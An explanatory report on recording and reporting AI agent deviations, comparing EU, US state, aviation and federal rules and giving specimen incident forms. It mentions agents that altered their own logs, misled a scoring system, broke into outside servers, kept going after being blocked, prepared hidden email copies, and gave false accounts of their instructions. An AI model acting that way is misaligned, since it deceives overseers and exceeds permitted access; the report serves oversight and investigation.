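An incident report needs to record both the setting a person chose and what they meant to approve, because the two can differ, as they did when Meta's Muse sold a keyboard.

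The report needs times from two clocks because one may be wrong, and an agent that controls a computer may be able to change the computer's clock. Suppose the hypothetical delivery drone logged its turn at 10:41:12. It logged its take-off at 10:30:04, but the ground station logged the take-off at 10:30:00. The drone's clock was therefore about four seconds ahead of the ground station's, so the turn happened at about 10:41:08 by the ground station's clock. The report should also give the time zone, which xAI left ambiguous when it announced the time of the edit to Grok's instructions.

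A name or number attached to a message shows only who the sender claimed to be. The report should record how somebody checked the sender's identity, for example with a cryptographic signature or a login, or state that nobody did. A reporter may also need to know where an agent's instructions came from to decide whether an event counts as an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a definition that US agencies published in October 2026, which covers only "uninstructed" actions and excludes an agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker.

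An incident report needs a separate field for gaps in the records, because a missing entry is evidence only if the log was working at the time. If the ground station's log was working at 10:41 and contains no command, that is evidence against a genuine order, but if the log stopped at 10:38, the missing command isn't evidence either way. CISA's checklist therefore includes whether an organisation can detect when its logging has degraded.

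### What the main proposals leave out

Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on what incident reports are for. A report could contain enough information to establish a cause, or it could only identify an event that deserves an investigation. The main proposals for what to record differ largely because they serve different purposes.

Ezell and colleagues concentrate on causes and ask for three kinds of information:

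- **Activity logs** record the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters. They include prompts, web pages, reasoning and actions.
- **System documentation and access** covers the exact versions, a history of changes, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Investigators may also need to run the system.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and any errors. It also includes the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

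Under this proposal, the incident report itself would contain only the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and logs with sensitive details removed. Developers and operators would keep the complete logs and change histories for investigators who request them. Some evidence would have to come from users, who know which accounts and permissions they gave an agent.

This proposal is the most useful for finding a cause because it links each kind of record to the causes that record can test. For example, logs from the scaffolding can show that an error message never reached the model. But the proposal has no separate fields for harm to others or confidence in a conclusion. It also relies on records from developers, operators and users, and doesn't include logs from an outside organisation whose systems an agent entered. In the Hugging Face case, those logs confirmed much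 of what OpenAI's own records showed.

The template that Sidhu and colleagues published in July 2026 is better suited to the first days after an incident, when little is certain. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and can link later reports to the first. The form has separate fields for behaviour and suspected causes, and the behaviour field includes the instruction "Avoid causal explanations".

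The form has no field for who authorised a task, who sent an instruction, or what the system itself reported. Reporters can tick several suspected causes but are not asked to give their evidence or confidence for each. Under the paper's separate monitoring guidelines, organisations should log deployment approvals and changes to tool access, so an operator who followed them would have some of the missing evidence.

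The OECD's 2025 framework is meant to make reports comparable between countries. To develop it, Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: a scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, a portal for product recalls and the OECD's own incident monitor. They kept the 29 that appeared in at least three of the four sources or added an essential detail, and seven of these are mandatory.

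That method favours information that existing collections hold, and none of the four sources was designed for investigating an agent's behaviour. In its summary, *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, the law firm Burges Salmon counts three criteria about the AI model and two about the system's task and autonomy. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters can also say whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people misused it or relied on it too much. These answers help with comparing many incidents, but people can't use them to identify the instruction or software change behind a single one. Perset and colleagues accept that some authorities may need additional guidelines to obtain information about causes from people with privileged access.

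Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase set out components for mandatory incident reports in a 2025 publication from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these components cover the type of incident, its harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. The harm component is unusually detailed and includes how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. For technical data, Dixon and Frase propose system cards, model cards and datasheets, which describe a system or its data in general. These documents can reveal known weaknesses, but not which prompt the system was using at the time of an incident.

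An operator could combine the proposals by using the form from Sidhu and colleagues for the first report and, for the investigation, keeping the records that Ezell and colleagues list. The operator would still need to add fields for authorisation, verified senders and the system's own account.

### Two specimen reports

The examples below fill in these fields for this report's two hypothetical cases, using invented details. In both, *observed* means something that a record or witness directly supports, and *inferred* means a conclusion drawn from it. The system's own account has a separate field because it may be false.

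The drone operator files this second report after the bench test:

| Field | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Authorised | Delivery along stored mission 114, approved by the flight manager. The duty operator could change the course. |
| Observed | The drone turned off its route at 10:41:08, ground station time. A camera showed it landing in a car park at 10:42:40, about 400 metres from the route. |
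| System's own account | The drone's log has an entry for a command to change course, with the ground station's sender number. |
| Instructions and senders | The ground station's log has no matching entry, though it recorded other events before and after the turn. The duty operator denies sending the command. Message signatures were off, so nobody can verify the sender. |
| Versions and changes | The operator updated the flight software two days earlier and loaded the mission that morning. |
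| Inputs and tests | The drone's final position estimate matches the car park. With its radio disconnected, the flight controller made the same turn on the bench. |
| Effects on others | No injury or damage. Two people moved out of the way. |
| Inferred | Misconfiguration 65%, fault 18%, outside interference 11%, unintended goal 6%. These figures depend on invented starting probabilities. |
| Missing | A comparison of the mission file with the operator's copy. The drone keeps no record of raw radio messages. |

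The matching position estimate weakens the case for false satellite signals, because spoofing would have left the drone's log showing it on course.

The website's editor files this initial report the morning after the political items appeared:

| Field | Entry for the news service |
|---|---|
| Authorised | Short summaries of local business news, as described in the launch plan that the managing editor approved. |
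| Observed | The service published nine items on national politics between 22:10 and 05:40. The publishing software and the web server, which have separate clocks, agree on the times. |
| System's own account | At 08:15 an editor asked the model why it had covered politics. It answered that an editor had requested election coverage. It had no access to the night's records. |
| Instructions and senders | The system prompt asks for "the stories that matter most to our readers". Two staff accounts can edit it, and neither logged in overnight. No editor confirms making a request. |
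| Versions and changes | The system prompt has not changed since March. The exact model version is unknown. |
| Inputs | The business feed returned no articles after 21:55. The general feed returned mostly election results. |
| Effects on others | About 3,000 page views (estimated). Editors found no false statements in six items and have not yet checked the other three. |
| Inferred | The empty feed and the broad wording of the prompt probably caused the change of subject (moderate confidence). A new model version or planted text in the feed remains possible. |
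| Missing | The model provider's transcripts and update history, and the feed supplier's explanation for the empty feed. |

If the editor had written "an editor requested election coverage" under *observed*, colleagues might have spent the morning looking for a person who didn't exist. Similarly, "the drone received a command" is an inference, because only the existence of the drone's log entry was observed. An agent's chain of thought also belongs under the system's own account.

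Later reports should add dated corrections and keep the earlier conclusions. When an explanation changes, as Anthropic's did between July and September 2026, readers need both versions to see which evidence changed it.

### Rewriting "the AI ignored its orders"

The sentence "the AI ignored its orders" makes four claims: somebody gave an order, it reached the system, an AI model handled it, and the model disregarded it. A report should state each claim separately and include only those the evidence supports. Depending on the case, the rewritten version might describe a lost message, a software rule or a model's action:

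- **Lost message (hypothetical):** "The operator pressed 'return home' at 14:20:05. The ground station logged the message as sent. The drone's log has no matching entry, and the drone kept to its course."
- **Software rule (the White Waltham crash):** "The pilot sent the shutdown command from the main controller. In automatic mode, the drone's software did not accept that command. The pilot then used the backup controller, and the drone came down."
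- **Model's action (Claude Haiku 4.5):** "The instructions told the model to stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times. Anthropic's explanation is that it expected another confirmation page."

Each version suggests a different remedy. In the hypothetical case, the operator might improve the radio link, while the White Waltham team needed software that accepts a shutdown in every mode. In the form case, a developer could give the agent a practice copy of the form that can't send anything. Describing all three as "ignored its orders" would have hidden those differences and suggested defiance.

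The same applies to verbs such as "refused", "escaped" and "decided". If an investigator has good grounds for using one, such as replays in which a model kept finding ways round a clear prohibition, the word belongs in the field for inferences, alongside that evidence.

### Evidence that ordinary monitoring misses

The news specimen has gaps because other companies hold some of the records. Participants repeatedly raised this problem at a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. More than 400 people from government, companies, universities and civil society took part. NIST's report on the workshop, published in November, largely collects their views, so it is a guide to what practitioners find difficult, not to how often each problem occurs.

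According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the report, technical records may be controlled by model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other suppliers. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. For example, the owner of the hypothetical website could require its model provider to keep transcripts for 90 days and announce every model update. But a small customer may have little power to negotiate such terms, which is one argument for a common standard.

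Participants also said that conventional security tools, which monitor networks, computers and user accounts, may miss important events. If an agent follows a planted instruction using its own valid password, the tools may record an ordinary login and file transfer. Participants therefore also wanted records of the agent's reasoning and execution. They wanted organisations to keep inventories of their models, data sources, agents, accounts and outside suppliers, so that responders know what was running.

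Because a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's did, a report should also let readers examine the actions separately.

Automated monitoring misses some incidents that people notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. A reporting form has to work for a customer who saw something odd but has no logs, which is a good reason to accept "unknown" as an answer.

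NIST intends to revise its guidance on incident response and log management, but MeriTalk reports that the plan sets no deadlines. In a March report, NIST (2026) had already noted repeated calls for guidance on monitoring incidents in deployed systems.

### How long to keep records

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic's policy in 2025, which was to store business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules.

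Keeping records for only 30 days would have been too short for several incidents in 2026. Philadelphia's police and the Australian government each waited more than two months to hear from the developer, and according to the opinion article in TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a May breach involving Gemini. These incidents happened mainly in training or testing, where the developer controls the logs, but an affected organisation with a 30-day limit would have lost its own records before it heard from the developer.

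Companies object to the cost of storage, but that cost depends on what they keep. A run of one million tokens is roughly 4 megabytes of text, so an operator with 10,000 runs of that size a day would need about 3.6 terabytes to keep 90 days of them. Saving 500 screenshots per run at 0.3 megabytes each would take another 135 terabytes. The operator could keep the text for longer and delete most screenshots sooner.

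Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer retention where the risk is higher, such as for agents that can spend money or use a person's accounts. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. This may make an investigation impossible, so Ezell and colleagues propose strict limits on who qualifies.

### Making changes to a log visible

Because agents may alter their own records, as some did at OpenAI, it helps if changes are easy to detect. Sidhu and colleagues want logs to be *tamper-evident*, meaning that an unauthorised change leaves a visible trace. A common way to achieve this is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry gets the code

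*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ)

where *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the code of the previous entry. If somebody alters entry 50, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the operator must regularly send the latest code to a computer that the agent can't reach.

The chain protects an entry only after the software writes it, so a false statement recorded by an agent gets a valid code like any other. The TechRadar article therefore recommends relying on logs that the receiving system creates, such as those of a database or an identity service, and treating the agent's account as an unverified claim.

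Tamper-evident logs can also conflict with privacy, because deleting someone's personal data changes the log. The operator can avoid this by storing the personal data separately and putting only its hash in the chain, calculated with a random number so that nobody can guess the data from the hash. The operator can then delete the data and the random number without breaking the chain, and the remaining hash shows that something was once there.

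### Privacy, trade secrets and near misses

Prompts, outputs and tool records can contain medical details, passwords or private messages. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop noted a tension between keeping these records for investigators and protecting the information in them. Removing names may not be enough, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data.

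Redaction can also destroy evidence. If a company removed the malicious email from a report on EchoLeak to protect privacy, it would also remove the instructions hidden in the email. A reasonable compromise is to mark each removal, describe the kind of text removed and let authorised investigators read the original. Replacing each person's name with the same code throughout would let other readers follow who did what.

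Developers similarly worry that disclosing system prompts, scaffolding and safety filters would let rivals copy them and attackers search them for weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposes a confidential reporting system in which only government agencies could see sensitive specifications. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse the evidence, and that the public can't check the regulators' conclusions. They suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends. For the most serious incidents, they propose supervised access to the model, possibly at the developer's offices.

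Individual engineers may also fear for their jobs if they describe a failure in detail. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation to the NIST workshop, Turri (2026) proposes a channel for AI like the one in aviation, where staff can file reports with identifying details removed. It would run alongside a mandatory federal collection of first-hand reports. Anonymous reports are harder to verify, so they may be more useful for finding problems than for establishing their causes.

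Dixon and Frase favour mandatory reporting of every incident and near miss, whatever its severity. Sidhu and colleagues warn that this could overwhelm reporters and the authorities who read the reports, but they also cite the argument that events which look trivial alone can together reveal a serious pattern. For example, OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board on 27 June 2026. A near-miss report then might have helped somebody connect the board with the heavy traffic a week later.

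One compromise would be to use a short form for near misses and require a full report only when an event recurs or could easily have caused serious harm. The current template from Sidhu and colleagues would need an added "none" option, because it requires reporters to select a type of harm.

### What press-based databases lack

The OECD's incident monitor finds events through news outlets, and the AI Incident Database also relies heavily on news articles. Ezell and colleagues note that the data in these databases does not include activity logs, system details or information about tools. Investigators can therefore use the databases to see which harms attract attention and in which sectors, but can rarely use them to test an explanation of a deviation.

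Incident databases use rather broad categories of cause. An AI Incident Database entry on Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, gives the technical cause as "distributional bias". More detailed records could show whether, for example, the problem came from instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Ezell and colleagues also describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database without these details might file both as collisions with the same technical cause, although engineers would need to fix different things.

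Reliance on the press also affects which events appear. The press is likely to report a database deletion that embarrasses a well-known company, but probably not a drone that lands safely in the wrong car park. Errors in early reports can also persist, as with the disputed role of rain in the OECD's entry on Amazon's drone crashes. Maintaining entries takes people and money, and in 2024 CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* described databases that depended on volunteers and irregular donations.

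The OECD plans to let people submit reports directly to its monitor. This could bring in first-hand accounts and events that journalists missed, but it wouldn't give the public access to a company's logs. Turri suggests linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, which list each system's purpose, inputs and responsible organisation. An investigator reading a brief public report would then at least know whom to ask for the missing records.

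## Who must report a deviation, to whom and how fast?

No general law requires a company to report every unexplained deviation. AI laws in the European Union, California and New York mostly require a report only after serious harm. Aviation authorities also collect reports of some events that hurt nobody. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices that cover more events. But these practices exclude events with certain causes, and an operator often doesn't know the cause when it has to decide whether to report.

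### The European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement. A provider must report a *serious incident* to the market surveillance authority, the regulator for product rules, in the country where it happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

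- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, even if it doesn't know why the system misbehaved. It must do so no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first.

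In July 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on start dates, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, and they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 73 probably has no systems to apply to, although Article 113 doesn't state this directly.

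Older systems may stay outside the rules for longer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling identical units without additional obligations. A significant change to the design ends this grace period. Providers that update their AI systems every few weeks will have to decide which updates change the design significantly.

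Article 73 also doesn't apply directly to drones or cars, which are on a list of products subject to only a few provisions of the AI Act. The Omnibus moves machinery to the same list, but the European Commission must add equivalents of several duties, including those in Article 73, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

Some reports will go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which must then inform the national authority. This applies to most high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and to those built into very large online platforms or search engines. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to keep data and documents, which could preserve evidence that the company would otherwise delete.

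Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on these models. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

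The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers that sign it commit to an initial report within 2 days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They also commit to sending updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing is voluntary, and the European Union says such codes have limited legal effect.

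### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used in training. A developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

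- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

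Under SB 53, only the deception category doesn't require harm, and it excludes tests designed to elicit deception. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' attempts to mislead the scoring system fell into that category. Lawyers could argue about whether they did, because a scoring system isn't obviously a control, and the agents' behaviour would also have to show a higher catastrophic risk.

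New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it covers similar incidents, but developers must report them within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would also require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### Drones and automated vehicles

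Aviation and road authorities base reporting duties more on what happened than on why. In the United States, the pilot of a small commercial drone has 10 days to tell the Federal Aviation Administration about a serious injury, or about damage of more than $500 to property other than the drone. This applies whether the cause was a gust of wind, a software bug or a stranger's command. If a drone kills or seriously injures someone, the operator must also immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently.

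Britain and the EU also require reports of some occurrences that could have endangered people but didn't, generally within 72 hours. The duty for drones depends on the type of drone and operation. Accidents and serious incidents must be reported without delay to an independent investigator, such as Britain's AAIB. Its task is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, so operators have less reason to hide mistakes. Nobody was hurt when the drone left its geofence over Salisbury Plain, but a pilot reported it, and the AAIB's findings came from that report.

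The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers and operators of automated cars to report certain crashes since 2021. Under its June 2025 amendments, they have five days to report a serious crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, even if the system did not cause the crash. NHTSA can then investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. The NTSB investigates some crashes of its choosing, but it can only recommend changes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who, like the AAIB, will investigate without assigning blame.

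The American crash-reporting rule doesn't cover a car that takes an unexplained turn and stops safely, whereas aviation authorities may hear about similar events involving aircraft.

| Rule | Main trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident with a highly capable general-purpose model | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
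| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| US small drones | Serious injury or damage above $500 | Federal Aviation Administration | 10 days |
| US automated cars | Serious crash with the system in use | NHTSA | 5 days |

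### The American "control incident"

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance on securing the closed environments where developers test models.

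The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write "AI". An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to make this change in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The term covers the same technologies that federal law defines as AI, so an "SI agent" doesn't have to be more intelligent than a person.

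An *SI control incident* is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. These must be meant to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An *SI control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

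These definitions don't require harm or any effect on an outsider, so they cover many more events than SB 53 or Article 73 do. They also cover agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error. A developer therefore can't exclude an event just by showing that someone misconfigured the test, as happened before Claude broke into real companies.

The ten practices follow the stages of an incident:

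| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access their task needs, and state its limits |
| | 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Run drills, and open a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary |
| | 4. Checking and protecting monitors | Keep agents away from monitoring logs |
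| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Preserve model weights, tool calls and reasoning |
| | 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Stop affected runs and replace exposed credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Share timelines and transcripts with their responders |
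| | 9. Notifying government | Meet legal duties, then report voluntarily to NIST and NSA |
| | 10. Informing the public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

National Law Review recommends that developers who use an AI model to analyse evidence have people verify the main facts and compare the results with those of a model from another family. It also recommends that, after an incident during training, developers avoid recovery methods that reward the behaviour or teach the model to hide it.

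### When the cause is still unknown

The agencies treat an action as instructed if it was caused by a planted instruction or a backdoored model (one that somebody has altered to misbehave on a hidden signal). They say in a footnote that such actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident. This distinction makes sense because hijacking an agent is a cyberattack, and organisations already have procedures for those. An agent that leaves its task without outside direction needs a different investigation and perhaps different training.

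But an operator can apply the exclusion only after finding the cause. In the earlier calculation for the hypothetical drone, the probability of outside interference was 60% before the bench replay and 11% after it. If this happened with an AI agent, the operator might file a cybersecurity report on the first day and discover a week later that it should have considered a control incident. If it waited for the replay before filing, it might miss a 72-hour deadline for reporting a cyberattack.

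A deviation can also have several causes. Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction to copy one file and then copies a whole database. The attacker directed only the copying of that file. The words "primary cause" leave room to treat the additional copying as a control incident, but the agencies' definitions don't explain how to divide such an event. They also don't specifically address instructions from another agent. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents accepted assignments from others working for the same operator. Those assignments didn't come from the operator or, in the ordinary sense, from an adversary, so the resulting actions were probably uninstructed.

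NIST is considering a similar division in its general guidance on incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and another would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A responder who can't yet tell an attack from a malfunction would need both parts.

A simple solution would be for the agencies to provide a provisional category, such as "suspected control incident, cause unknown", that operators could revise later. Operators could send the same report to the people who handle cyberattacks and to those who study AI behaviour. They can already do this voluntarily, but without a shared category, two companies may file identical events differently.

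### Four events under the rules

The table uses the hypothetical drone and news service, the Medicare access and an agent caught before it did harm to show how much the rules differ. The last example is the OpenAI agent whose scripts for secretly copying outgoing email never ran. Except where noted, each entry treats the rule as if it applied when and where the event happened.

| Event | EU AI Act and code | California and New York | Aviation rules | NIST, NSA and CISA practices |
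|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands in a car park | No | No | Not under the US small-drone rule; possibly in Britain or the EU | Probably not |
| News service publishes politics | No | No | Not relevant | Probably not |
| Agent enters the Medicare portal | Not as it happened | Probably not | Not relevant | Yes, as a control incident |
| Agent prepares hidden email copies | No | Probably not | Not relevant | Probably a near miss |

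The **drone** injured nobody and damaged nothing. Article 73 doesn't apply directly to drones, even if their flight software contains AI, and a delivery company isn't normally a frontier developer. Whether a European operator had to report would depend on the type of operation and the danger to the two people who moved out of the way.

The American practices also don't fit the drone well. NIST, NSA and CISA describe agents as systems that typically include a generative model, which an ordinary flight controller doesn't have. If the drone did have one, whether the deviation counted as a control incident would depend on its cause. A stranger's command would count as an instruction from an adversary. If someone had loaded the wrong mission, the drone would have followed its operator's instructions. An unintended goal could produce a control incident, but the probability of that cause was only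 6% after the bench replay.

The **news service** isn't a high-risk system, and nobody suffered serious harm. It might be an agent, because it has a generative model and publishes without approval, but nine apparently accurate items on the wrong subject are hardly a "significant" breach of the operator's controls. A false accusation against a named person would be more serious, but it would not automatically be reportable under the AI Act, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems.

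In the Medicare case, the agent kept going after it was blocked, with no sign that anyone had told it to. That fits the definition of a control incident even if the agent read no personal records. California and New York would require a report only if there were something more, such as a death, an injury or deception that increased a catastrophic risk. EU rules did not cover the case because it happened in Australia with an internal model. If a model on the European market entered a similar service in the EU, the code might require its developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

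The **hidden email copies** never left the training environment. An agent preparing to email a secret recipient creates a foreseeable risk of a control incident, so "near miss" fits best. Some reviewers might call the preparation itself a control incident if it broke an explicit rule. Among the laws, California's deception category comes closest to covering this case, but the public account doesn't show that the agent was trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring or that it increased a catastrophic risk.

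### Waiting to be told

Delays can occur before a developer discovers an incident and between discovery and reporting. Anthropic discovered the false tip to Philadelphia's police after 72 days and told the department nine days later. If the reporting period had started at discovery, Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour deadline by six days but met a 15-day deadline. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before discovery, which depended on how Anthropic monitored its models.

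The 84-day figure for the Medicare case comes from a TechRadar opinion article, not an official account. The article doesn't separate the time OpenAI took to notice the access from the time it then took to contact Australia, so readers can't tell whether a reporting deadline or better monitoring would have helped more. The article's figure of about four months for Google's Gemini breach isn't directly comparable, because public confirmation may come later than notice to the victims.

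To make such delays comparable, a reporting form could record the dates when the action began, when anyone at the developer first saw signs of it, and when the affected organisation heard about it. A deadline that starts at "awareness" could start at very different times depending on whether an early alert, such as the one OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack, counts as awareness.

### Reporting before there is an explanation

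An early report can reach people who hold evidence while they still have it. A cloud company can preserve a log, and a website owner can look for files that an agent left behind. An authority can also notice that unexplained events at two companies involve the same server name or planted text, a connection that each company might miss on its own.

Companies have reasonable objections to some reporting rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from an organisation set up by AI developers, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. It also warns against legally requiring companies to report whenever they exchange safety information. A company might not warn a competitor about a weakness if doing so meant it had to file a report within 72 hours.

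The objection about time is strongest when the report must explain the cause, and weaker when authorities accept a short factual notice and wait for the explanation, as they can under Article 73. A notice that an agent entered a named server at a certain time requires little analysis and is less likely to need correction than one that blames a hacker.

Reading a false alarm takes fewer resources than investigating it. Suppose 500 companies each file 40 short reports a year, and an official spends half an hour on each report. Reading all 20,000 would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. If officials then commissioned detailed investigations of just 1% of the reports, there would be 200 investigations. The six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits, so 200 on that scale would use $80 million. These volumes are invented, but they suggest that authorities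 could accept many reports if they investigated few of them closely.

Legal exposure is harder to reduce. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the American practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. They also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for documents during lawsuits. They advise companies to have a lawyer direct some investigations so that those investigations are protected from disclosure. This may encourage staff to write frankly, but it can also keep the findings from the people affected.

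A company may also avoid investigating if a finding would create a duty to report. The 15-day limit in Article 73 helps, because it starts when a provider becomes aware of a serious incident, even if the provider hasn't found the cause. However, an event counts as a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so a provider that never examines the connection could claim that it wasn't aware of one. Rules based on events that staff can see, such as an agent entering another organisation's server, would make that claim harder to defend. Aviation reporting similarly focuses on injuries, damage and dangerous occurrences.

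### The organisations on the receiving end

A TechRadar article, whose author's company sells security services, criticises the American practices for neglecting the organisations that agents enter. By its count, about half of the incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time, yet the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that do. The article adds that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, its computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens an agent uses in someone else's system. The agencies also tell the developer to cancel only the credentials it controls.

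The complaint is partly fair. According to National Law Review, the practices call for developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts. An outsider that received all this would know far more than the Australian government or Philadelphia's police did at first. But the practices are voluntary, so they can't give an outsider a right to the information.

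Article 73 of the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports to public authorities but create no general duty to notify an organisation whose systems an agent entered. California's Office of Emergency Services must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but the reports the office receives aren't covered by the state's public records law, so a victim may learn nothing from a report about its own case. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require notice when personal data is involved.

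Contract terms that require notice of incidents wouldn't have helped the Philadelphia police, who had bought nothing from Anthropic. Those without a contract can publish a contact address for security reports and keep their logs longer. They can also report an intrusion as a cybercrime without first determining whether a person or an AI agent was responsible.
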